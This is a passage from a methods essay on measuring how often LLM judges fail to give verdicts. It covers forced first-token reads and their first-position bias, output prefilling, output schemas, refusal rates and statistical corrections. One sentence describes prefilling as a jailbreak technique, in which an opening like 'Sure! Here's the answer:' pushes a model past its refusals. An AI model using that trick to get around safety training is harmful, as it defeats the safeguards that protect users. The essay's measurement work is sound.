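A first-token read avoids both parsing and truncation, but it assumes that the first token is the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. The model may begin with a word that isn't one of the options, as in "I believe the answer is A", which the paper calls misalignment. It may also begin with a permitted letter that is only part of a sentence, as in "A possible answer could be C", which the paper calls misinterpretation.

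Checking whether the most likely token is a permitted letter detects misalignment but not misinterpretation, because "A" passes the check whether it is a verdict or an indefinite article. Using X and Y as labels avoids this ambiguity, though a judge can still start its reply with one label and end up choosing the other.

Numerical ratings can also be misread, because a number may take more than one token. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a judge that scored replies from 0 to 100. A check before the main run showed that the judge's first token was almost always a single digit, so reading only that token would have recorded a score of 85 as 8. Every coherence score would have fallen below 10, and the study's quality filter would have rejected every reply without raising an error. The researchers fixed the problem by switching to a schema, but the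 judge then tended to give round numbers. A seven-point similarity scale avoids the truncation because each rating is a single digit.

### Forced reads and position bias

Villuri and colleagues measured how a forced read affects position bias. They tested five open-weight judges: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The judges rated 620 pairs from JudgeBench and 419 from LLMBar, a set of short instruction-following comparisons. They saw every pair in both orders, and every prompt ended by asking for exactly one character.

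For each pair, they read a verdict from the judge's first token and also let the judge write a reply, which they parsed for a verdict. They counted a pair as compliant if, in both orders, the judge's most likely first token out of its whole vocabulary was one of the two verdict tokens. This first-token compliance is a narrower test than whether the judge performed the rating task, because a judge that writes two paragraphs of comparison and then chooses X has performed the task but fails the test.

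The table gives eight of their ten conditions. In the last column, the researchers used the first token when it was a permitted verdict and generated text when it wasn't.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict tokens | First-token compliance | Flip rate, first token only | Flip rate, text where needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | LLMBar | X/Y | 1.000 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.998 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
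| Phi-3.5-mini | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.971 | 0.544 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-4B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.885 | 0.658 | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | 1/2 | 0.676 | 0.905 | 0.783 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.663 | 0.875 | 0.787 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | A/B | 0.661 | 0.847 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3-8B | JudgeBench | X/Y | 0.506 | 0.731 | 0.511 |

Compliance depends on the model, the prompt and the task together. Qwen3-8B began its reply with a verdict on every LLMBar pair but on only about half of the JudgeBench pairs, whose technical questions invite step-by-step work. Replacing the labels X and Y with 1 and 2 raised its JudgeBench compliance by 17 percentage points. Model size did not predict compliance, since the 4-billion-parameter model complied more often than both the smaller and the larger one.

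The two methods differ only on the non-compliant pairs. Villuri and colleagues combined 924 of these pairs from five conditions. When the answers swapped places, the forced-read verdict flipped on 829 pairs (89.7%), and the verdict parsed from generated text flipped on 439 (47.5%). The difference is 42.2 percentage points (95% interval 36.5 to 46.7).

With two slots and no ties, a verdict flips exactly when the judge picks the same slot in both orders, as in the bread example. The 89.7% is therefore also the share of pairs on which the forced read gave the same slot both times.

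A judge choosing at random could pick the same slot twice on any one pair, but across many pairs it would pick the first slot twice about as often as the second. On 827 of the 829 pairs, the forced read picked the first slot both times. When these judges were about to write something other than a verdict, comparing the two verdict tokens mostly showed which answer came first in the prompt.

### Why accuracy hardly changed

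A researcher who checked only accuracy would probably have missed this. The two methods gave the same accuracy in four of the ten conditions and differed by more than a point in only three. The largest difference was 6.7 points.

The arithmetic explains why. When a verdict flips, the judge picks the better answer in one order and the worse answer in the other, so it is right exactly half the time. Let $f$ be the flip rate and $c$ the share of non-flipping pairs on which the judge picks the better answer. If both orders count equally, then

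$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}f + (1-f)\,c$$

If $c$ is also about one half, accuracy is about one half whatever the flip rate. Villuri and colleagues report that both methods were near chance on the non-compliant pairs. These judges mostly could not identify the better answer, even after writing about it, so replacing their uncertain verdicts with a fixed choice of the first slot barely lowered accuracy while nearly doubling the flip rate.

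They conclude that forced reads mislead people who audit a judge much more than people who use one. I think this holds only if the user balances the order of the answers. If a researcher compares chatbots X and Y and always puts X's answer first, every read that locks to the first slot counts as a win for X. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because it averages over both orders.

### When the first token is a verdict but not the conclusion

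A judge can also begin its reply with a permitted verdict and then, after further reasoning, end with a different one. Villuri and colleagues compared the first token with the final verdict on 300 compliant pairs for each of four judges.

| Judge | Final verdict contradicted the first token |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15 of 271 (5.5%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14 of 257 (5.4%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 of 285 (2.8%) |
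| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 300 (0%) |

The totals fall below 300 where the parser found no final verdict. In a typical contradiction, the judge opened with X, compared the two responses and concluded that Y followed the instruction better. Phi-3.5-mini led with a verdict on 97.1% of pairs but contradicted that verdict about as often as Qwen3-4B did, so high first-token compliance doesn't guarantee that the first token matches the final verdict. The researchers report no correlation between compliance and contradiction rates, but with only four judges, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

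These contradictions determine the error rate of a procedure that Villuri and colleagues propose to reduce computation, shown in the last column of their results. Software reads the first token and generates a reply only when that token isn't a verdict. In their data, this avoided 85.5% of the generation but substituted a wrong verdict on up to 5.5% of compliant pairs. That seems worthwhile for a large run, as long as the researcher measures the contradiction rate on a sample first.

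### Limits of the forced-read result

The 924 pairs all come from Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench. Llama-3.1-8B had one non-compliant pair and Phi-3.5-mini had 18, too few to analyse, so the study can't show whether another model family would also lock to the first slot. The pooled number also overstates the variety of the evidence, because JudgeBench has only 620 pairs and three of the five conditions use the same model on the same pairs with different verdict tokens.

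None of the judges has more than 8 billion parameters. The researchers left out the largest commercial models because their providers don't expose the necessary probabilities. They also excluded 88 replies, all from non-compliant pairs, that had no verdict even after 1,500 tokens.

The results of Cappelletti and colleagues suggest that forced reads are not always this bad. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token was a permitted letter only 9.5% of the time. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted letters, the model answered 63.1% of the questions correctly, far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Most of those correct answers must have come from forced reads, so the letter probabilities evidently contained a good deal of information even when the model would have begun with another word.

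Difficulty may explain this. If a model can answer an exam question without working through it, it may favour the right letter before it writes anything. When it needs to work through two technical answers to compare them, its preference at that point may depend only on their order. If so, forced reads will be least reliable on close or difficult pairs, which are often the ones researchers most want to measure.

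### Output prefilling

Cappelletti and colleagues propose output prefilling to make the model's first token more likely to be an answer. The software writes the start of the reply, for example "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and the model continues from there. This needs no extra training or generation.

| Model | Permitted first tokens on MMLU | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|
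| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Prefilling produces large gains, but Phi-4 still began its reply with something other than an option on most questions, so researchers need to check the result for each model. Prefilling also worked better than adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options. That instruction helped some models and hurt others. On a set of easy science questions, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%.

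These were multiple-choice questions with known answers. Villuri and colleagues call prefilling a plausible remedy for judges but did not test it. A prefilled judge might still choose the first slot, but with a permitted token that passes the compliance test. Researchers would need to swap the order of the answers to find out.

Prefilling may also hide refusals. The technique began as an attack on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to continue with text it would otherwise refuse to write. A judge that would have refused to compare two passages about COVID-19 could return a letter if the software has already started its reply with "my answer is".

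### Should researchers enforce a schema?

After the failed pilot, Ayyagari required both families of judges to fill in a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. In the full study, each of four judges gave valid verdicts at least 99.8% of the time on every benchmark it completed. The worst case was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Arena-Hard, with 94 of 50,000 verdicts missing. The first version of the paper reported no parse errors, and the revision corrects this. Ayyagari recommends that all future benchmarks with model judges enforce a schema.

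The order of the fields resolves much of the apparent conflict with the forced-read result, where a guaranteed verdict caused the problem. Villuri and colleagues read the verdict before the judge had written anything. In Ayyagari's schema, the judge writes its explanation first, so the probabilities of A, B and tie depend on that explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues give a proof that helps to locate the difference. Let $Y^*$ be the correct answer, and let $Z$ be the product, over the positions in that answer, of the share of probability that the model gave to permitted tokens. If the format allows $Y^*$, then

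$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z} \geq P(Y^*)$$

because $Z$ can't exceed 1. Blocking forbidden tokens therefore never makes the correct answer less likely. But the proof compares the two methods after the same prompt and the same reasoning. A schema that asks for the verdict first removes the reasoning, so the guarantee doesn't cover that change.

The proof also counts an answer in the wrong format as wrong, which makes sense for a mathematics test, but a compliance check is meant to show whether the judge rated the pair. If a judge was about to refuse, forcing it to choose gives it some chance of picking the better answer. The proof would count this as an improvement, but the researcher could no longer see that the judge was going to refuse.

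### Reasoning inside a schema

Putting the explanation first may have its own drawback. Nguyen and colleagues had models join the last letters of several names, reasoning either inside a JSON field or freely, with a separate step to extract the answer. Free reasoning was more accurate for four of the six models in one comparison, including Qwen3-1.7B (66.1% against 45.4%), but Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON (78.4% against 72.4%). With the same prompt and format, blocking tokens that would break the format generally helped, so the researchers attribute the losses to the prompt and format.

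*The Format Tax* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Requests for structured output lowered the performance of every open-weight model in its tests, while recent closed models were mostly unaffected. Letting a model reason freely and format its answer afterwards recovered most of the loss. Neither paper tested judges, so the size of the drop for pair ratings is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much judges gain from writing an explanation before the verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, removing the explanation made many judges less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

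Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found some evidence for putting the verdict first. Their judges decided whether a single answer met a criterion, and the researchers measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also produced better results when the researchers used the verdicts to train other models, especially when the judge was weak. They suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. But checking one answer against one criterion is probably easier than comparing two long answers, so I would still put the explanation first in a difficult pair rating.

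### A refusal followed by a valid verdict

An explanation field accepts any text, including "I can't compare these answers", but the schema still requires A, B or tie afterwards. The verdict is still forced, but at the end of the reply instead of the start. A researcher can find the refusal by reading the explanation, which isn't possible with a bare letter, but a script that collects only the verdict field will miss it.

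A valid format is weak evidence about content in other tasks too. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compares models that handle orders, with and without an enforced schema. The share of correct results went from 83.0% to 81.3% for one model and from 31.3% to 30.7% for another, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. Likewise, the 99.8% in Ayyagari's study measures how often the software obtained a verdict, not how often the judge compared the answers.

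One remedy is to add a fourth permitted value, such as "no verdict", so that the judge can decline without breaking the format, and to save the explanation with it. Some judges may overuse this option, which the researcher can test for using pairs with an obvious winner. Where the provider exposes probabilities, the software can also save the total probability that the judge gave to the permitted values before they were rescaled to sum to 1. A low total at the verdict field would mark pairs where the judge would probably have written something else without the schema.

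Another remedy is to let the judge write freely and constrain only the end of the reply. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that applies the constraint when the model would otherwise stop, and it added fewer than 15 tokens. They also tested a second model that extracts the answer from the first model's text. For a pair rating, the second model would also need a "no verdict" option, because without one it could turn an undecided reply into a choice.

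Neither Ayyagari nor Villuri and colleagues directly tested whether an explanation-first schema prevents the lock on the first slot. The full study in *Pinned and Still Unstable* always showed the reference answer first, and the pilot that swapped the order used free text. A direct test would use pairs on which a judge doesn't lead with a verdict, and collect verdicts in both orders, with free text and with the schema. If the schema produced noticeably more flips than free text, and most of them favoured the first slot, it would be forcing choices the judge had not made.

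## Measuring the non-compliance rate

The non-compliance rate is a fraction:

$$\text{non-compliance rate} = \frac{\text{requested ratings that the judge did not perform}}{\text{requested ratings}}$$

Researchers usually count the requests for which their software recorded no verdict, rather than identifying non-compliant responses directly. That count includes readable verdicts that a strict parser rejected, and it misses responses where the software recorded a stray letter or a forced read as a verdict. Most published figures are therefore rates of missing verdicts, which can be higher or lower than the true non-compliance rate.

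### One log, three rates

Suppose a researcher sends ten pairs to a judge in both orders, which takes 20 calls (requests to the model). The provider's filter blocks both calls for pair 3 and returns no text. For pairs 7 and 9, the judge writes an essay with no conclusion in one order and gives a verdict in the other. The remaining 14 calls produce verdicts.

| Unit and denominator | Calculation | Rate |
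|---|---|---|
| Calls without a verdict, out of all calls | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Pairs missing a verdict in at least one order, out of all pairs | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Replies without a verdict, out of replies that contained text | 2 of 18 | 11% |

All three figures are correct. The rate per call measures how often the judge fails, and the rate per pair measures how much data a flip rate will lose, since a flip rate needs both verdicts. The 11% covers only the calls where the judge wrote something. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on COVID-19, 41.7% of all 1,000 requests produced no verdict, while 22.4% of the non-empty responses were malformed.

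The non-compliance rate per pair depends on both the rate per call and how often the same pairs fail in both orders. If a share $p$ of calls fails in each order, the share of pairs missing at least one verdict lies between $p$, when the same pairs fail both times, and $2p$, when different pairs fail each time. If failures in the two orders were independent, it would be $1-(1-p)^2$.

Failures can cluster heavily on particular items. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) prepared nine versions of each of 245 harmful requests, with different parts in English, Chinese or Spanish. They asked a judge whether each version kept the intent of the original. The judge returned an empty reply for 117 of the 2,205 comparisons (5.3%). If failures at that rate had been independent, about 39% of the requests would have had at least one missing verdict. Only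 16 of the 245 (6.5%) did, and ten of those had no verdict for any version. Requests about chemical or biological harms accounted for 105 of the 117 empty replies, and the overall rate of 5.3% does not show that most of the verdicts on that subject were missing.

Retries also change the rate. If the researcher in the example repeats the four failed calls, and the judge returns verdicts instead of the two essays but the filter blocks pair 3 again, 2 of the 20 requested ratings (10%) are still missing. Counted over all attempts, the judge failed 6 times in 24, or 25%. A judge that reaches 10% only after retries is less reliable than one that starts there, so a paper needs to report both the first-attempt and final rates. It also needs to state whether the retries used the same settings, because a retry with a higher token limit measures compliance under different conditions.

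Some researchers set a maximum non-compliance rate before they start. Ayyagari ran a short check of each judge before its full run and aborted any rerun in which more than 1% of verdicts failed to parse, lowering the limit to 0.5% after the first rerun. The low rates in the finished data therefore come partly from this rule, and a researcher who uses the same judges without it may see more failures.

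### The three outcomes in JudgeSense

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu and colleagues recorded refusals separately from malformed output for 25 judges. The benchmark has 880 items in four tasks. The judges saw every item under two wordings of the instruction, and saw each prompt again unchanged. They also saw every pair in both orders.

| Task | Items | Permitted answers | Malformed rate, lowest to highest judge |
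|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | 0–11.4% |
| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0–0.8% |
| Relevance of two passages to a query | 250 | A or B | 0–22.4% |
| Preference between two chatbot answers | 130 | A or B | 0–43.2% |

Each call ends in a verdict, a refusal or malformed output. A verdict is a reply that the parser can match to a permitted answer. A refusal is a reply that the provider marks as declined, usually with no text. Malformed output is a completed reply that the parser can't match. All judges had the same limit of 1,024 tokens, because a tighter limit for some would have cut off their explanations and raised their malformed rates.

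Providers mark refusals with different codes. Anthropic's service returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, services compatible with OpenAI's return "content_filter", and Google's returns "SAFETY" or "RECITATION". A script that recognises only Anthropic's code would misclassify every other provider's refusals and report a refusal rate of zero for those providers. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore keep a single list of accepted codes and save the original code with every reply.

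The codes don't capture every refusal. If a judge writes "I'm sorry, but I can't compare these answers" and the provider marks the reply as a normal completion, *JudgeSense* classifies it as malformed. A refusal rate of zero in its results means that the provider flagged no refusals, but the judge may still have refused in ordinary text.

### Refusals that depend on wording

Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate three refusal statistics. The refusal rate is the share of all calls that the judge or its provider refused. The other two statistics use prompt pairs, each made up of two wordings of a prompt about the same item. An item may contain one text or two. The refusal discordance rate is the share of pairs in which exactly one wording led to a refusal, and the consistent refusal rate is the share in which both did.

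With $r$ for the refusal rate, $D$ for the discordance rate and $C$ for the consistent rate, counting refused calls gives

$$r = C + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

If a judge rates items under two wordings equally often, an overall refusal rate of 20% could mean that it refused 20% of items under both wordings, or that it refused 40% under one and none under the other. In the first case, the subject matter is probably the cause. In the second, the wording, which should not affect the judgment, determines whether the judge rates some items. These cases need different remedies, and the overall refusal rate isn't enough to choose between them.

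### How much the rates vary between judges

On the COVID-19 passages, 23 of the 25 judges had a refusal rate of zero. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of calls and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7%. (The counts in the paper's appendix give 24.9% for Sonnet, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) No judge had a flagged refusal on the factuality or coherence task.

Malformed output was more widespread. On the relevance task, the median judge's malformed rate was 0.7%, but Gemma 4 31B's was 9.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rates on both pair tasks, and its preference run stopped after 44 of 260 planned rows. These rates exclude refused calls from the denominator.

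The coherence task produced almost no malformed output, although it had the most permitted answers. The prompts may explain this. All five coherence wordings told the judge to reply with just a number, while two of the relevance wordings didn't ask for only a letter, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. A judge that explained its choice in response to those two hadn't clearly broken an instruction.

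The same judge's malformed rate can also vary by task. Qwen3.8-27B had a rate of 11.4% on factuality, 0.2% on coherence, 1.1% on relevance and 3.8% on preference. As with first-token compliance, a researcher can't assume that a judge's rate in one study will hold in another.

Even within one task, the non-compliance rate can vary with the text being rated. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) evaluates a system that answers questions about drugs in two modes. The judges returned verdicts that the software couldn't parse for 47–50% of answers from one mode and 30–35% from the other. Answers from the first mode were prose containing several claims, which may have made a single verdict harder to give. An average over both modes would hide this difference, so researchers who compare two systems need a separate rate for each.

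### Correct format and valid verdicts

A judge can give a clear verdict in the wrong format, as Devstral Small 2 probably did when it wrapped its replies in code-block markers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the verdict is clear separately from whether the format is correct. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Human annotators compared the answers in each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In the main test, the judge gives its verdicts on all five criteria in a single reply.

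Strict format compliance is the share of replies that follow the requested format. The valid-verdict rate is the share of expected verdicts that the parser recovers. The first rate counts replies and the second counts verdicts, and the format requires five verdicts per reply. If a judge omitted the safety verdict from every reply, its strict format compliance would be 0% and its valid-verdict rate 80%. If it gave all five verdicts but opened every reply with an unwanted greeting, strict compliance would again be 0%, but a tolerant parser could still recover every verdict.

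| Judge | Valid-verdict rate | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.9% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.3% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3% | 46.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.2% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.9% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 27.8% |
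| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 31.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.7% | 25.7% |

The weakest judges also had the lowest valid-verdict rates, but above about 95% the rate is a poor indicator of quality. GPT-4o-mini gave more valid verdicts than Qwen3-32B but agreed with the annotators much less often. A program that declared a tie on every criterion would have a perfect valid-verdict rate and agree with the annotators 47.7% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini did.

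The percentages are averages over the seven languages. More than half of the pairs are in English, but English counts for only one seventh of each average. Suppose a judge gave valid verdicts on all pairs except 70% of the 200 Yoruba pairs. The average over languages would be 90%, while about 94% of all expected verdicts would be valid. The average is better for detecting a language that fails, but the overall share gives a better estimate of how many verdicts a whole run will lose.

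When Mikhailov and colleagues asked for explanations, they also measured how many expected verdicts came with an explanation of at least three tokens. This minimum is very low, and an explanation can meet it without mentioning either answer.

### What to report

In *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined 24 papers on model judges. Some researchers excluded ties, refusals and invalid output, while others counted them as one of the valid answers. The researchers almost never presented their method as a deliberate choice.

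Their checklist for reporting has eleven items. The ones that bear most directly on compliance ask researchers to:

- report the rates of abstention, ties and invalid output as results in their own right;
- state how they handled those outcomes beside every score;
- give coverage, the share of items on which the judge committed to an answer, together with the performance on those items.

They give the example of two judges that each have a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.7. If one abstained on 40% of the items and the other on 5%, their scores are not comparable, because the first may have skipped the hardest items. They also suggest checking whether abstention depends on item difficulty, the criterion, the prompt or the model.

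Reporting the invalid rate takes little work because the counts are already in the log. But a single rate isn't enough for a compliance check, since "invalid" can cover a block by the provider, a refusal written by the model and a formatting error such as a missing bracket. A table of raw counts by outcome, condition and order of presentation would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

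### Intervals for small failure counts

A test with no failures doesn't show that the rate is zero. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials. With no failures, the square root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

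When $\hat{p}=0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$. For 300 trials, the upper limit is $3.84/303.84$, or about 1.3%. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* reports this interval for Llama-3.1-8B, whose final verdict did not contradict its first token on any of 300 pairs. A failure rate just under the upper limit would produce more than 1,200 failures in a run of 100,000 ratings.

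The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 4.1% to 15.0% if 8 of 100 calls fail, and from 6.5% to 9.8% if 80 of 1,000 fail. A pilot of 100 calls is therefore enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to distinguish a 5% failure rate from a 12% one.

The Wilson formula assumes that trials are independent, which isn't true when failures cluster. It gives an interval of about 4.4% to 6.3% for the study by Zhou and colleagues, where 117 of 2,205 comparisons had empty replies. Treating each of the 245 requests as a single unit, with its own share of missing verdicts, gives roughly 3% to 8%. The wider interval is the better guide to the rate to expect with new requests.

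A cluster bootstrap handles the same problem by simulation. It repeatedly samples whole items at random with replacement, keeping all the calls for each item, and recalculates the rate for each sample. Bellibatlu and colleagues used 2,000 such samples for their agreement scores. Sampling single calls instead would treat the two orders of one pair as separate evidence.

### Comparing two conditions on the same pairs

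Suppose a laboratory has a judge rate the same 300 pairs before and after fine-tuning, and counts how many ratings it performed each time.

| | Complied after | Did not comply after |
|---|---|---|
| Complied before | 268 | 20 |
| Did not comply before | 5 | 7 |

The non-compliance rate rose from 12 of 300 (4%) to 27 of 300 (9%). Both rates come from the same 300 pairs, so treating them as two unrelated samples would discard information.

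McNemar's test uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If fine-tuning made no difference to the overall rate, a changed pair would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Here 20 of the 25 changes were towards non-compliance. With $b$ and $c$ for the two counts of changed pairs, the exact two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

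The exact McNemar test compares $b$, the number of pairs that failed only in the first condition, with $c$, the number that failed only in the second. Its two-sided p-value is twice the smaller binomial tail probability (capped at 1), which gives about 0.004 for $b=20$ and $c=5$. The two failure rates alone don't determine this p-value. If no pair had failed in both conditions, the same rates would have come from $b=27$ and $c=12$, and the p-value would be about 0.024.

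*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* uses this test to compare forced reads with generated text. On 420 pairs, the two methods disagreed about whether the verdict flipped. Only the forced read flipped on 405 of these, and only the generated verdict flipped on the other 15. The test gives a p-value of about $10^{-99}$, but it treats the pairs as independent, so the paper relies on a clustered interval instead.

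Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions. Zhou and colleagues used it to check whether empty replies depended on which of the nine language versions the judge saw. Each version had between 11 and 16 missing verdicts, and the test gave a p-value of 0.006. This suggests that the language version mattered, but the result depends on only six requests, which had verdicts for some versions and not for others. Requests with the same outcome in all nine versions don't affect the test. With so few items, the approximation used to calculate the p-value is probably rough.

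### When another model labels the replies

Software can count provider codes, but it can't easily distinguish a written refusal from an essay that ends in a choice. Researchers with thousands of free-text replies may therefore ask another model to classify them. They can measure the classifier's mistakes only by comparing a sample of its labels with human labels.

Overall agreement is a poor measure when non-compliance is rare. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example of 100 items, ten of them in the rarer class. A classifier that finds five of the ten and makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 95% and a kappa of 0.64. One that never assigns the rarer label still has an accuracy of 90%, but its kappa is 0. A refusal classifier could therefore reach 90% accuracy without detecting any refusals.

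The closest evidence on how well models label compliance comes from safety research. In that field, "compliance" means giving harmful help, so the findings don't transfer directly to rating tasks.

Zhou and colleagues had people label 185 replies to harmful requests. Both of their automatic judges matched the human labels more often on whether a reply was a refusal than on whether it complied unsafely, though this comparison was post hoc and the sample was small. The paper's largest effect was a difference in Mistral Small 4's refusal rate between two versions of the same requests. The estimates of this difference were similar with both judges, at 13.7 and 12.1 percentage points.

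Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight models grade the same 900 replies as refusing, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Each model labelled between 38.4% and 61.4% of the replies as something other than refusing, and between 1.0% and 24.8% as compliant.

These results do not fully support the claim that graders agree on refusal. The ranges for non-refusal and compliance are almost equally wide, at 23.0 and 23.8 percentage points. In relative terms, the compliance rate varied far more, by a factor of about 25, compared with 1.6 for the non-refusal rate. Extreme graders account for much of the non-refusal range, since the middle half of graders differed by only 7.1 points on non-refusal, compared with 16.4 on compliance.

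Three smaller graders caused most of the disagreement about compliance. Bin Safi used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reference, without claiming that its labels were correct. Gemma 2 9B gave a different label to 138 of the 152 replies that Gemini labeled compliant, marking 137 of them evasive. Many of the harmful requests asked for a story or a historical account, and the smaller graders appear to have treated that framing as evasion even when the reply contained the harmful details.

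Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliant label on a second set of 900 replies, yet it agreed with the reference on 78.0% of them. Agreement was this high because most of the replies were refusals, which the model recognised fairly well.

Counting how often a classifier uses each label detects this failure without any human work. Bin Safi's original rule flags a grader if it uses a label at most a third as often as another grader that gives that label to at least 10% of replies. For pair ratings, classifiers are probably most likely to confuse a verdict with an essay that leans towards one answer. If a classifier never uses "essay with no conclusion" on hundreds of long replies, the researcher should read some of those replies.

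Evaluators also need to settle the definitions before labelling starts. Bin Safi had to decide how to classify replies that explained how to protect card data when the request was for a way to steal it. Calling such replies evasive instead of refusals raised one grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 points. This change and two later revisions raised the rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, although the replies had not changed.

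Human labels are also imperfect. Two annotators agreed on 85.0% of 40 replies from the first set and 78.9% of 38 from the second. When annotators disagree this often, the researcher can report the range of non-compliance rates that the annotators' different interpretations would give.

### Correcting the rate for classifier errors

A researcher who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the overall figure. Sensitivity is the share of non-compliant replies that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of compliant replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate combines correct flags with false ones:

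$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the share of answers that a judge marks as correct. The same algebra works for a compliance classifier.

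Suppose the classifier flags 8% of replies as non-compliant, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.08 + 0.97 - 1}{0.90 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.05}{0.87} \approx 5.7\%$$

Out of 1,000 replies, about 57 would be non-compliant, and the classifier would flag about 52 of them. It would also flag about 28 of the 943 compliant replies. More than a third of its flags would therefore be wrong, even though it correctly classifies 97% of compliant replies. The correction adjusts only the total and can't identify which flags are wrong.

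The researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that accounts for this. In this example, with human labels for 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant replies, the interval would run from about 0.1% to 9.4%. With 1,000 labelled compliant replies, it would narrow to between 3.6% and 8.2%. Labels for compliant replies matter most here because nearly all the replies are compliant, so a small error in specificity considerably changes the estimated number of false flags. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two.

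With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes a case in which specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In the example above, any observed rate under 3% would also give a negative estimate, because the classifier would be expected to flag 3% of replies even if all were compliant.

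*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50 should be replaced, because the denominator is then 0.10 and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

The human-labelled sample can have a different share of non-compliant replies from the main data, but the classifier must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Fine-tuning the judge could break this condition. If the original judge refuses with "I can't compare these answers" and the fine-tuned one changes the subject, a classifier that looks for explicit refusals will miss more non-compliant replies after fine-tuning, and compliance will appear to improve. Labelling a sample of replies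 from each version would reveal the error.

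## Scoring pairs that have no verdict

Suppose a judge compares chatbots X and Y on 100 questions, 60 about cooking and 40 about medicine. It rates every cooking pair but refuses to rate half of the medical pairs.

| Topic | X wins | Y wins | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| Medicine | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 42 | 38 | 20 |

Let $a$ be the share of all pairs that X won, $q$ the share with no verdict, and $v$ the share of those missing pairs that X would have won. X's full win rate is then

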